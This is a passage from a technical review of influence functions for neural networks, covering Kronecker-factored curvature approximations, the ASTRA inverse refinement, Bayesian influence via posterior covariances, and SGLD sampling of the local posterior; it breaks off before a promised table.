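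Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a, which includes a constant 1 for the bias, by a weight matrix W to get s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s. The gradient with respect to the weight in row j and column i is then gⱼaᵢ. Each entry of the layer's Gauss-Newton matrix is the average over the data of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ, a product of two inputs and two gradients.

1. Run the training examples through the network. For each one, draw a label from the model's own predictions and backpropagate to get a and g in every layer.
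2. Ignore the curvature between weights in different layers. This leaves one block per layer.
3. Average the products of inputs and the products of gradients separately, which gives two small matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and B = E[ggᵀ]. Approximate the average of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ by AᵢₖBⱼₗ.
4. Find the eigenvectors pᵢ of A and qⱼ of B. Each pair gives one eigenvector of the approximate block, whose eigenvalue is the product of the two separate eigenvalues. Stopping here gives an older method called K-FAC.
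5. Keep these eigenvectors but replace each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient in its direction, Λᵢⱼ = E[(pᵢ·a)²(qⱼ·g)²].
6. To multiply a gradient by the damped inverse, arrange the layer's part of the gradient as a matrix V. Calculate qⱼᵀVpᵢ for every pair, divide each result by Λᵢⱼ + δ, and rotate back to the original coordinates.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries. A and B have about a million each.

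An example with a single weight shows why step 5 helps. Suppose a = 2 and g = 0 on half of the examples, and a = 0 and g = 2 on the other half. The weight's gradient is always zero, so its true curvature is zero. K-FAC estimates the curvature as the average of a² times the average of g², which is 2 × 2 = 4. EK-FAC gives the correct value of zero.

Because of step 2, EK-FAC can remove a flat direction from the calculation without treating it correctly. In Model A the two weights are in different layers, so the approximation keeps only the diagonal of S·vvᵀ, namely Sb² and Sa². This diagonal matrix is invertible whenever a and b are nonzero, even though the exact matrix is singular. Without damping, the approximation then gives a response of 2rᵢxᵢ/S for the product c, which is twice the correct value for any nonzero a and b. With k layers of one weight each, the response would be k times the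 correct value.

### Measuring the cost of each approximation

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each of these simplifications reduces the accuracy of influence estimates. They trained small tanh networks without weight decay on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and varied the training time, depth and width. They compared the exact Hessian, the full Gauss-Newton matrix, its layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For each setting, they retrained 5,000 networks, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

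They used no damping because it would affect the five matrices differently. Instead, they replaced each inverse with a pseudo-inverse that ignores eigenvalues of magnitude 0.0001 or less. To test how well an approximate inverse undoes the Hessian, they multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian. The error is how far the result is from the original gradient.

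In general, a smaller error went with a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did best, usually by a small margin over the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the layer-by-layer version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table divides the total increase in error and the total loss of LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into shares for each step. These are for networks of depth 8 and width 16:

| Step | 10 epochs: error, LDS loss | 100 epochs: error, LDS loss | 1,000 epochs: error, LDS loss |
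| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| Kronecker factors (EK-FAC) | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

The last two steps caused between 71% and 93% of the error in every setting. But a step's share of the error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused only 4% of the error but 72% of the drop in LDS. The residual part of the Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues, therefore contained useful information early in training. We would not have expected this, because a negative eigenvalue can reverse the sign of a predicted movement.

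After 1,000 epochs, this step hardly mattered, and ignoring the links between layers accounted for the largest share of the loss in LDS. These shares don't measure absolute losses, though. Hong and colleagues found that the scores rose and then levelled off with longer training, while the differences between the methods shrank. Greater depth lowered the LDS for every method, including the exact Hessian, so a more accurate curvature estimate doesn't remove the effect of depth that Basu and colleagues had reported.

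The pseudo-inverse also limits what we can conclude, because the same cutoff removes a different set of directions from each matrix and Hong and colleagues did not test other cutoffs. In Model A, for instance, the cutoff would remove the flat direction from the exact matrix, but the layer-by-layer matrix has no flat direction.

### Refining the inverse

ASTRA, the method that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues propose, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it. Let G be the average Gauss-Newton matrix and P its EK-FAC approximation. The aim is to find the vector u that solves (G + δI)u = ∇φ. LiSSA, the iterative solver mentioned earlier, takes repeated steps

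u ← u − α[(G + δI)u − ∇φ],

where α is the step size and the bracket measures how far u is from solving the equation. These steps make fast progress along steep directions and very slow progress along flat ones. ASTRA multiplies the bracket by (P + δI)⁻¹, which makes the steps longer in directions where the curvature is small. With α = 1, its first step from zero gives exactly the EK-FAC estimate. Further steps use products with the real G, so they can remove the errors in P.

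In Model A, the undamped layer-by-layer estimate of the response of c is twice the correct value. If we start the correction from this estimate and use α = 0.1, each step reduces the error by a fifth. The estimate is 11% too large after 10 steps and 1% too large after 20.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested ASTRA on fully connected networks trained on two regression and two image datasets, a ResNet-9 trained on part of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. They also tested an image classifier whose training they deliberately stopped after three epochs, with 30% of its labels randomised. For each setting, they retrained the model on 100 random halves of the data, using 10 to 100 seeds per half.

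The damping δ is usually chosen by hand, but the comparison of EK-FAC and ASTRA derived it from the training time, which gave values between 0.0009 and 0.1. Both methods used the same δ, so a difference between their scores comes from the accuracy of the inverse and not from a different amount of damping.

ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost all settings after 200 to 300 iterations. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging influence scores from several networks trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. The largest improvement was for ResNet-9, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions. EK-FAC makes further assumptions about convolutional layers, such as that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated, so ASTRA had more error to correct in that network.

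In some settings, notably on FashionMNIST, ASTRA's advantage was much clearer after averaging. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the main problem differs between settings. Where it is the choice of minimum, a better inverse for a single network can't help much until averaging has reduced that problem.

They also tested directly whether weakly curved directions matter. With the damping reduced to 0.0001, they kept only the part of the solution in directions whose EK-FAC eigenvalue was above 0.1, then 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. Including the directions with smaller eigenvalues clearly raised the LDS on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. In Ma and Nyarko's test, by contrast, adding more of the weakly curved directions brought little improvement, although the methods and networks were different.

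The result is evidence against discarding all but the steepest directions. It doesn't show how to treat an eigenvalue of zero, because the smallest eigenvalues included were around 0.00001. At that size, a damping of 0.0001 already reduces the contribution to about a tenth of what the plain inverse would give.

### What the improvements imply

One reading is that influence functions had performed poorly largely because of inaccurate numerical work. A more accurate inverse predicted retraining better in the digit networks and in most of the ASTRA experiments, where both methods used the same damping. There would be no reason to expect this improvement if inverse curvature had no bearing on retraining. We think this is good evidence that inverse curvature carries useful information even in networks whose Hessians are typically singular.

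One can accept all these results and still reject the classical formula, because none of the experiments inverts a singular Hessian, which has no inverse. Basu and colleagues damp the Hessian, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* damps it and restricts it to one layer, and ASTRA solves a damped Gauss-Newton problem. Hong and colleagues come closest to the undamped formula, but their cutoff discards the degenerate directions in dispute. The improvements show that solving the regularised problem accurately is worthwhile, but not that the regularised problem handles degenerate directions correctly.

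An LDS of 0.6 is also well short of 1, but some of the gap may come from variation between seeds in the retrained networks. Suppose changing the seed causes ten times as much variance in φ as changing the subset. By our calculation, even a perfect prediction of each subset's average φ would then correlate at only about 0.30 with φ from single training runs. Averaging 10 runs per subset would raise this to 0.71, and averaging 50 to 0.91. We therefore can't treat one minus the LDS as the formula's error, let alone as the part of that error due to degeneracy.

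### Separating the causes of mismatch

Unfinished training is the easiest cause to isolate, because we can train for longer without removing any data. In the ImageNet control, this produced large changes in loss. The decomposition by Bae and colleagues, described earlier, isolates the same cause with a different objective.

The evidence is mixed on whether the starting point for retraining matters. Basu and colleagues compared retraining from scratch with retraining from the trained parameters and found similar correlations and only small differences in the parameters. Bae and colleagues found large differences between the two for most of their networks. The LDS experiments above train from new random starts, so scores of 0.5 or 0.6 show that influence estimates keep some predictive value when the starting point changes.

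Averaging the outcomes over seeds, as the LDS experiments do, isolates seed noise. Averaging the influence estimates over several trained networks reduces their dependence on any one minimum. ASTRA improved its results by averaging influence estimates this way, which is evidence that one network's curvature does not fully predict the average outcome of training, however accurately we invert it.

Large perturbations matter even when the Hessian is perfectly well behaved, as deleting point C from the three-point regression showed. Basu and colleagues found in preliminary tests on Iris that the estimates were accurate for small groups of examples but poor for large ones. Heo and colleagues isolate part of this error by keeping the same damped Gauss-Newton matrix and adding a second-order term for the observable. If u is the predicted parameter change from removing a group, their estimate is

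∇φ·u + ½uᵀH_φu,

where H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. The extra term contains the interactions between pairs of removed examples. On six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, this estimate tracked the effect of removing groups substantially better than the plain sum of influences.

The correction accounts for the curvature of φ but leaves the predicted parameter change as it was. For the deletion of C, it raises the predicted change in test loss from 0.429 to 0.520, but the actual change is 1.920. Most of the error in that example comes from the predicted parameter change, so the correction can't remove it.

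Degeneracy is the only cause that no experiment here isolates. The Iris comparison with and without weight decay comes closest, but it also changes the damping and perhaps the convergence. A cleaner test would add flat directions without changing the function the network computes. We could split each hidden unit of a converged network into two copies, each with half the original outgoing weight, and retrain the original and wider networks from their current parameters on the same reweighted data. If the formula became less accurate only for the wider network, with the damping and total training time held fixed, the new directions or the altered training dynamics would be responsible. Letting both runs converge would help distinguish these two explanations.

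Even this would test only exactly flat directions, which a pseudo-inverse can often handle. To test directions like the one in Model B, where the loss grows as w⁴, we would need minima with similar loss and eigenvalues but different higher-order behaviour. We know of no retraining experiment that compares such minima.

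## The case for posterior covariance in place of inverse curvature

Derivatives at a single parameter setting can miss the response to reweighting, as they do at the centre of Model A. To draw on the loss at neighbouring settings as well, we need a rule for how much each setting counts. Bayesian statistics has one in the posterior, a probability distribution over parameters with density

p(w) ∝ π(w) · exp(−βL(w)).

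The prior π(w) is a weighting that doesn't depend on the training data. The exponential gives more weight to parameters with lower total loss L, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. If each example's loss is the negative log-probability of its label and β is 1, the distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For neural networks, researchers usually replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters, which gives the local posterior.

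### A derivative without a Hessian

Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of an observable φ over the posterior. With weights ωᵢ on the examples, it is a ratio of two integrals:

⟨φ⟩ = ∫ φ(w) π(w) exp(−β Σⱼ ωⱼℓⱼ(w)) dw / ∫ π(w) exp(−β Σⱼ ωⱼℓⱼ(w)) dw.

Differentiating either integral with respect to ωᵢ puts a factor −βℓᵢ(w) inside it. The quotient rule then gives, at ω = 1,

∂⟨φ⟩/∂ωᵢ = −β(⟨φℓᵢ⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ℓᵢ⟩) = −β · Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

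The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the negative of the covariance, so the derivative is β times the BIF. Kreer and colleagues state the identity for β = 1, where the derivative and the BIF are equal.

The result makes sense because raising ωᵢ by a small ε multiplies the posterior density at each w by about 1 − εβ(ℓᵢ(w) − ⟨ℓᵢ⟩). This lowers the density where example i has above-average loss and raises it where the loss is below average. If φ tends to be high where ℓᵢ is high, its posterior average falls.

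The derivation requires the integrals to converge and to allow differentiation under the integral sign, but it doesn't require a minimum, a gradient or an invertible matrix. The loss can have kinks, like the hinge loss that made Koh and Liang's estimates inaccurate, and φ can be discontinuous, as classification accuracy is. Elliott and Murfet point out that the identity is exact for any posterior, regular or singular, and for any number of examples.

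### Where the identity comes from

Physicists know this result as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. A system's response to a small push depends on how its quantities fluctuate together when nothing pushes it. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with a simulated 20 × 20 grid of magnetic spins, split into two halves by a wall with one gap. Comparing a spin's covariance with the total of each half shows which half the spin belongs to. At moderate temperatures, its covariance with its own half is more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the critical temperature, where distant spins become correlated, the ratio falls towards 1. What the covariances show about the grid therefore depends on β, even though the grid itself doesn't change.

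Elliott and Murfet trace the identity in statistics to Gustafson (2000). The primer cited above describes him as differentiating with respect to case weights, while *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) describes him as differentiating with respect to the prior. The difference matters little, because raising the weight on example i by ε changes the posterior exactly as multiplying the prior by exp(−εβℓᵢ) does.

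In 2018, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan applied the identity to variational Bayes, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution that is typically too narrow. They used the identity in reverse, computing corrected covariances from the sensitivities of the approximate averages.

*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2024) estimates how much an observable's posterior average would vary across different datasets. The bootstrap does this by rerunning the posterior sampler on many resampled datasets, but the infinitesimal jackknife needs only one run. For each example, it calculates the posterior covariance between the observable and the example's log-probability, then multiplies it by the number of examples. The variance of these values over the dataset is used for the estimate.

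They prove that this variance estimate converges to the right value if the number of parameters is fixed, a single parameter setting is best, and the information matrix there is positive definite. They also show that the estimate is generally inconsistent if part of the posterior stays spread out however much data arrives, as it does in a model with a separate parameter for each small group of examples. The covariances are still exact first derivatives, but the higher-order terms no longer become negligible. A neural network's posterior also has directions that the data never determine, so covariances may be unreliable for predicting the effects of large changes to the training set.

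Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance formula appeared earlier in this work and in a paper by Iba. They claim that the version for the local posterior is new, as is its application to large language models trained in the usual way.

*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2026) derives the same covariances by measuring how far the whole posterior moves when the examples' weights change. The local influence of an example is the posterior variance of its log-probability, which is the negative of its BIF on its own loss. The sum of these variances over the dataset is the complexity penalty in Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data.

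Plummer's formulas for linear regression let us test the derivative on point C, the high-leverage observation from the three-point regression. With a flat prior, C's local influence is 0.85. The corresponding measure for deleting C, twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posteriors with and without it, is 2.19. As a point's leverage approaches one, the deletion measure goes to infinity while the local influence stays finite. Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance therefore doesn't remove the error from extrapolating a derivative to a deletion.

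### What the covariance becomes in a regular model

If ŵ is an isolated minimum with a positive definite Hessian, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the data accumulate. Its mean is ŵ and its covariance matrix is (βH)⁻¹, which is wide where the loss curves gently and narrow where it curves steeply. Expanding φ and ℓᵢ around ŵ and taking the covariance term by term, as Kreer and colleagues do for β = 1, gives

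∂⟨φ⟩/∂ωᵢ ≈ −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ − (1/2β) · tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹),

where H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of φ and ℓᵢ, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The leading term is the classical influence function. The inverse Hessian appears because the covariance of this Gaussian happens to be an inverse Hessian. H grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the trace term shrinks faster than the leading one.

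Replacing the prior with the Gaussian term that localizes the posterior changes the matrix to (βH + γI)⁻¹ and the leading term to the damped formula with δ = γ/β.

In the three-point regression with a flat prior and β = 1, the posterior for the slope is exactly Gaussian, with mean 1 and variance 1/14. The influence of C on the slope is −3/14, as before. The influence of C on the loss at the test point (2, 1) is −0.520, of which −0.429 is the classical term and −0.092 is the trace term.

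The trace term arises because extra weight on C narrows the posterior as well as moving it. The test loss curves upwards, so a narrower posterior has a lower average loss. Retraining produces a single slope with no spread to narrow, and the derivative of its test loss is exactly −0.429. The covariance is therefore 21% too large as a prediction for retraining, and we can reduce this error only by raising β.

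Kreer and colleagues count sensitivity to such higher-order terms as an advantage of their method. They are right if the posterior average is the quantity of interest. But if neither H_φ nor Hᵢ has negative eigenvalues, the trace can't be negative, so this term lowers the predicted average test loss no matter which example gains weight.

The expansion also leaves out corrections of the same size, because it treats the posterior as exactly Gaussian. Elliott and Murfet include the third derivatives of the loss. For the one-dimensional loss L = ½λx² + (α/6)x³ plus a positive quartic term that keeps the minimum unique, the covariance between x and x² is about −2α/(λ³β²). A Gaussian centred at zero would give zero because it is symmetric, whereas α skews the posterior. They also cite a theorem that, even in regular models, the Gaussian approximation fails once β falls below roughly 1/√n.

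### Singular models and the learning coefficient

When H is singular, the posterior still exists, but in some directions it is no longer close to Gaussian. The splitting theorem gives coordinates u, in which the loss is quadratic, and z, in which it is g(z). The integral over u is Gaussian, so inverse curvature still gives the covariance there. The remaining integral, of exp(−βg(z)) over z, accounts for all the behaviour that the Hessian misses.

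Watanabe's theory handles degenerate losses using resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. If the loss is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), we can find new coordinates in which it can be written as a product of powers, such as s²t⁴, times a factor that is never zero. The new coordinates may map a whole line to a single point in the old ones, and we have to track how they change volumes.

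For x⁴ + y⁴, the substitution y = sx is enough. The loss becomes x⁴(1 + s⁴), where 1 + s⁴ is never zero, and the area element dx dy becomes |x| dx ds. The loss is below ε when |x| is less than about ε^(1/4). Integrating |x| up to this limit gives an area proportional to ε^(1/2).

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε in this volume. For a regular model with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose radii shrink like √ε, so its volume shrinks like ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. In a singular model, λ is usually smaller because more of the nearby parameters fit almost as well as the best one. If two factors of the product tie for the smallest exponent, as in a²b², the volume gains a factor of log(1/ε) and so shrinks slightly more slowly. The multiplicity m is the number of factors that share the smallest exponent.

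| Minimum | Parameters d | d/2 | λ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression with one slope | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Model A, ordinary minimum | 2 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Model A, centre | 2 | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| Model B, w⁴ | 1 | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

At its ordinary minima, Model A has the same coefficient as the one-slope regression, even though it has an extra parameter. The coefficients should match because the two models compute the same functions.

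Watanabe proved that β times the posterior average of the excess loss tends to λ as β grows. The earlier estimates of λ use this quantity. The expected error of Bayesian prediction from n examples is about λ/n, compared with d/(2n) in the regular theory.

This connects to influence because raising all the example weights together has the same effect as raising β. The average excess loss is about λ/β, so for large β, the derivatives of the average total training loss with respect to the n weights add up to −λ/β. The classical formula gives zero for each derivative because ∇L is zero at a minimum. In a regular model, the trace terms add up to −d/(2β), so the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2 for influence as well.

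But λ determines only this sum, and only for the total loss. To find how the sum divides among the examples, or how a particular test loss responds, we still have to calculate the covariance, usually by sampling.

In *Linear Response Estimators*, Elliott and Murfet prove that covariances under the posterior for a finite dataset approach the corresponding population values, even in singular models. They let nβ go to infinity while β goes to zero, and assume an analytic model and a bounded parameter space. The theorem bounds the difference between the two covariances, but in a regular model both tend to zero, so a small difference doesn't guarantee a small relative error. The theorem also applies only to exact posterior averages, not to estimates from the approximate samples used in practice.

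### When examples disagree along the set of minima

In most of the singular cases so far, every example has the same loss at all the minima. Elliott and Murfet call the underlying condition essential uniqueness, meaning that all the best parameters give the same distribution. It holds whenever the model can reproduce the true distribution, but if a model can't fit its data, the loss on individual examples may differ between minima even though the total is the same.

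The loss on a single training example can vary among parameters that all minimize the total loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, an angle θ, and its predictions on two training inputs are cos θ and sin θ. Both labels are zero, and the loss is half the squared error. The total loss is ½cos²θ + ½sin²θ = ½ for every θ, so every angle is a minimum, but the loss on the first example, ½cos²θ, ranges from 0 to ½.

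With a uniform prior, the posterior is uniform over θ for every β. The average loss on the first example is ¼ and its variance is 1/32, so the derivative of the average loss with respect to the example's weight is −β/32. Its magnitude grows in proportion to β because any extra weight makes the angles with cos θ = 0 the only minima. At β = 1,000, the formula predicts that an extra weight of 0.01 lowers the average loss by 0.31, which is more than the entire loss of ¼, while the exact decrease is 0.19.

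If the observable varies along the minima but the example's loss doesn't, the response usually stays finite as β grows. Upweighting the example then shifts some posterior mass along the minima. How much this changes the posterior mean of φ depends on the prior, just as the pseudo-inverse estimate for such observables depended on the optimiser and the starting point.

### The posterior answers for the two small models

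For Model B, with its loss w⁴, we use a flat prior. All the numbers below are our own calculations. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−βw⁴), whose variance is

Γ(¾)/(Γ(¼)√β) ≈ 0.338/√β,

where Γ is the gamma function. The average of w therefore responds to a tilt at the rate −0.338√β. This is finite for every β but has no limit as β grows, as we should expect when the minimum itself moves at an infinite rate. For β = 10,000 the rate is −33.8:

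| Tilt ε | Covariance prediction, −33.8ε | Exact posterior average of w | Minimum of w⁴ + εw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | −0.0034 | −0.0034 | −0.029 |
| 0.001 | −0.034 | −0.032 | −0.063 |
| 0.01 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | −3.4 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

For small tilts, the covariance predicts the posterior average well, but the average moves much less than the minimum. For large tilts, the average follows the minimum, but the covariance's linear prediction is far too large. So the covariance doesn't reliably predict the movement of the minimum over any range of tilts.

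A damped formula would give −1/δ for the same response, and with δ = 0.03 its predictions almost exactly match those of the covariance in the table. Sampling the posterior to predict the position of w therefore still requires an arbitrary constant, β instead of δ.

The covariance estimate is correct for w³, which responds to the tilt at the finite rate −¼. The covariance of w³ and w is the average of w⁴, which is 1/(4β), so multiplying by −β gives −¼ for every β. The damped formula gives zero for every δ, because it multiplies by the gradient of w³, which is zero at the minimum.

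The product c = ab at the centre of Model A is a similar case. Give a and b independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and precision (the reciprocal of the variance) 1, and set β to 1. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(−½Sa²b² − ½a² − ½b²). The loss on example i is a constant minus rᵢxᵢc plus ½xᵢ²c². The posterior is symmetric in c, so c has no covariance with c², and the response of its average is

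∂⟨c⟩/∂ωᵢ = rᵢxᵢ · Var(c).

The product of two standard Gaussian variables has a density proportional to K₀(|c|), a Bessel function with a mild logarithmic peak at zero. Multiplying this by exp(−½Sc²) gives the posterior density of c, and integrating gives

Var(c) = [1 − 2z(K₁(z)/K₀(z) − 1)]/S, with z = 1/(4S).

| S | Posterior response of c, as a multiple of rᵢxᵢ/S | Damped formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
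| 100 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10¹² | 0.93 | 0 |

The best-fitting c responds at the rate rᵢxᵢ/S, so the correct multiple is 1. The posterior's multiple approaches 1 only logarithmically, because the prior pulls c towards zero and the crossing of the two valleys concentrates probability near zero. Still, a multiple of 0.87 is useful when every damped formula gives zero. This is the clearest advantage of the covariance that we have found in either model.

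The response of the weight a at the centre is less informative. Reversing the signs of both a and b leaves c unchanged, so a and ℓᵢ have zero covariance and the average of a doesn't respond. A training run would end at one of the two new minima, but the posterior average includes both, and their shifts in opposite directions cancel.

### Does training resemble posterior sampling?

A posterior covariance predicts how an average over the posterior responds to reweighting the training data. Retraining produces the endpoint of an optimiser, or the mean of many endpoints if we average over seeds. We can use the covariance to predict the effect of retraining only if the posterior average and the retrained result respond to reweighting in the same way.

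In a quadratic valley, posterior covariances correctly predict how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) responds to reweighting an example, but this has little to do with Bayesian sampling. If the gradient noise averages to zero, the mean position of SGD settles where the average gradient is zero. Extra weight on example i moves that point at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, regardless of how the noise spreads the parameters around it. Good predictions in nearly quadratic networks therefore provide no evidence that SGD samples from a posterior. The resemblance between SGD and posterior sampling matters in degenerate directions, where the case for replacing the classical formula is also strongest.

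Even if the training endpoints followed the posterior exactly on the original dataset, their distribution would also have to stay close to the posterior on reweighted data, because the identity describes how the posterior changes with the data weights.

Several papers argue that SGD resembles sampling from a Bayesian posterior. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei modelled SGD as a random process fluctuating around a minimum and related its long-run distribution to a posterior, but they assumed a quadratic loss. In "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" (2020), Mingard and colleagues found similarities between the two in experiments. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to extend the argument to degenerate minima.

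They treat training as diffusion through a porous material. Ordinary Brownian motion covers a distance proportional to the square root of time. Late in training, network weights usually move more slowly than that, as though they were finding their way through narrow passages. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe the spread of many training runs with a diffusion equation that allows for this slowing, and assume large batches, a single diffusion coefficient D for each region, and a steady state. In their simplest case, the steady-state density of SGD is proportional to

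exp(−L(w)/(nD)).

This is a posterior with a flat prior and β = 1/(nD). D depends on the local learning coefficient, so different regions have different effective temperatures. Within one region, covariances at the matching β would give the right response, as long as the reweighting didn't also change D.

To test the steady state, they trained many identical small networks with SGD to separate two interleaved half-moons of points, and drew approximate posterior samples. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the probability each method gave to each cluster. SGD gave one cluster more probability than the posterior did. After they adjusted the SGD distribution for the temperature their theory predicts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

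However, the adjustment contains a length scale that was chosen by comparing the theoretical and observed SGD distributions at several values of the scale, so their agreement is partly due to fitting. The agreement also concerns the total probabilities of clusters, whereas the local BIF depends on covariances within a single cluster.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker measure how fast the weights move in larger networks. For three small language models, the distance grows as time to the power 0.32 to 0.49, compared with 0.5 for Brownian motion. They present these results as support for a predicted inequality, d_s ≤ λ, where d_s measures how quickly the runs spread into new regions and λ is the learning coefficient. But they calculate d_s by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so λ cancels and the inequality holds exactly when the exponent is at most ½. The test therefore confirms only that the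 weights spread more slowly than in Brownian motion.

The exponent is 0.004 or less for three image classifiers fine-tuned with a low learning rate, so ten times as many steps increase the distance by about 1% at most. The weights may already have reached equilibrium in a small region, or they may move too slowly to explore the region at all. The small exponent fits either explanation, but only equilibrium would support a comparison with posterior samples.

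The theory doesn't cover Adam, which trains most language models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also qualify their central claim in the conference abstract by adding "(if it exists)" to their description of plain SGD's steady state. They note that label randomness could keep the weights circulating indefinitely instead of settling.

Our small models give another reason for doubt, at least for gradient descent without noise. In Model B, a run of training time τ responds to a tilt at a rate of about −0.4τ, and the posterior responds at −0.338√β, so the two match if β is about 1.4τ². In the model with the angle θ, the loss on the first example responds at −τ/8 on average over starting angles, and the matching β is 4τ. For τ = 100, β must therefore be about 14,000 in Model B and 400 in the angle model. If a network contains both kinds of direction, no single β reproduces the response of a training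 run in both.

Noise might bring the two closer together. The theory of Hennick and De Baerdemacker lets β vary from region to region, but it assigns each region a single temperature, and here both kinds of direction could occur at the same point.

Retraining from a new random start adds another source of error, because the local posterior covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network and a new run may end in a different neighbourhood with different covariances. Averaging over several trained networks helped the inverse-Hessian estimates and should help here too.

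## Sampling the local posterior, and what its settings decide

The covariance formula avoids the inverse Hessian but requires averages over a distribution of networks, each with millions of weights. Nobody can calculate these averages exactly, so researchers estimate them from samples drawn with a randomised version of gradient descent. Two of the sampler's settings, β and γ, define the distribution and therefore what the covariance measures. The other settings determine how closely the samples follow that distribution.

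### Why the sampling stays local

A posterior over all parameter settings covers far more than the trained network. In a layer of 100 hidden units, reordering the units gives 100! equivalent copies of almost every minimum, and there are usually other solutions. A chain of small random steps that starts at one minimum has no realistic chance of visiting the rest.

Elliott and Murfet's simulation of a grid of magnetic spins shows how much this can matter. At low temperature, either almost all the spins point up or almost all point down. The full distribution includes both cases, so any two spins have a large covariance. The simulation got stuck in one case, where the spins hardly fluctuate, so the measured covariances were far smaller. Elliott and Murfet compare this with neural networks, where researchers also sample within a single basin.

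For data attribution, a single basin is usually what we want, because the question concerns a particular trained network. Kreer and colleagues therefore use the local posterior from *The Local Learning Coefficient*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − ½γ|w − ŵ|²).

The second term pulls the parameters towards their trained values ŵ. In directions where the loss is flat, the samples have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, so a larger γ keeps them closer to ŵ. If training stopped early, the pull also prevents the sampler from continuing to train the model.

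L is the total loss, so βL equals nβ times the average loss. Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single setting, partly because it isn't obvious how many examples' worth of evidence a training run extracts from n examples.

### From random steps to an influence estimate

The standard sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Each step changes the parameters by

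w ← w − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) · Σₖ ∇ℓₖ(w) + γ(w − ŵ)] + √ε · ξ.

The sum runs over a random batch of m training examples, ε is the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The update is gradient descent on the loss plus the pull, with noise from ξ added. The noise keeps the parameters moving, and for very small steps their long-run distribution is the local posterior.

The estimate of the Bayesian influence function (BIF) then takes five steps:

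1. Start a chain at ŵ.
2. Run the current network on every training example and query of interest, and record the loss on each.
3. Draw a batch and update the parameters. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chain has T draws, leaving out an initial burn-in period if desired.
4. Run C such chains with different random numbers and pool their CT draws.
5. For each pair of training example and query, take the sample covariance of the two recorded losses and reverse its sign.

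Multiplying the result by β gives the derivative of the query's average loss with respect to the example's weight. The sampler needs gradients only for its own batches. All the other examples need just a forward pass, repeated at every draw.

Kreer and colleagues often report the correlation instead of the covariance, so that examples with highly variable losses don't dominate. The correlation is convenient for finding related examples, but it changes the influence estimate. It divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the query's loss and the training example's loss. For a given query, the first is the same for every training example, so only the second can change their ranking.

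The sampler can also move some weights and hold the others at their trained values. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues sample only the attention weights in some runs, and both the attention and feedforward weights in others. Holding a weight fixed is equivalent to pulling it toward its trained value with infinite strength, so the estimate omits any influence that would act through that weight. Fixing weights can also remove flat directions. In Model A, where only the product c = ab matters, fixing a at a nonzero value leaves an ordinary regression in b, and c still responds correctly.

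### Has damping returned under another name?

Where the loss is roughly quadratic, the derivative of a local posterior average is, to leading order, the damped influence function with δ = γ/β. The method therefore seems to have only moved the arbitrary constant from the formula to the sampler.

Kreer and colleagues derive this correspondence themselves, and call the local BIF a higher-order generalisation of the damped formula. They reply to the objection by noting that the covariance contains terms the damped formula lacks, and that the pull belongs to an explicitly stated distribution, for which the covariance identity is exact. They also describe the damping as vanishing, because H grows with the number of examples while γ stays fixed.

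The damping in their published runs is far from zero. It equals γ/(nβ) on the scale of the average loss. The table shows this ratio, which we calculated, and how much weight the leading term gives to directions with different curvatures of the average loss, relative to a flat direction.

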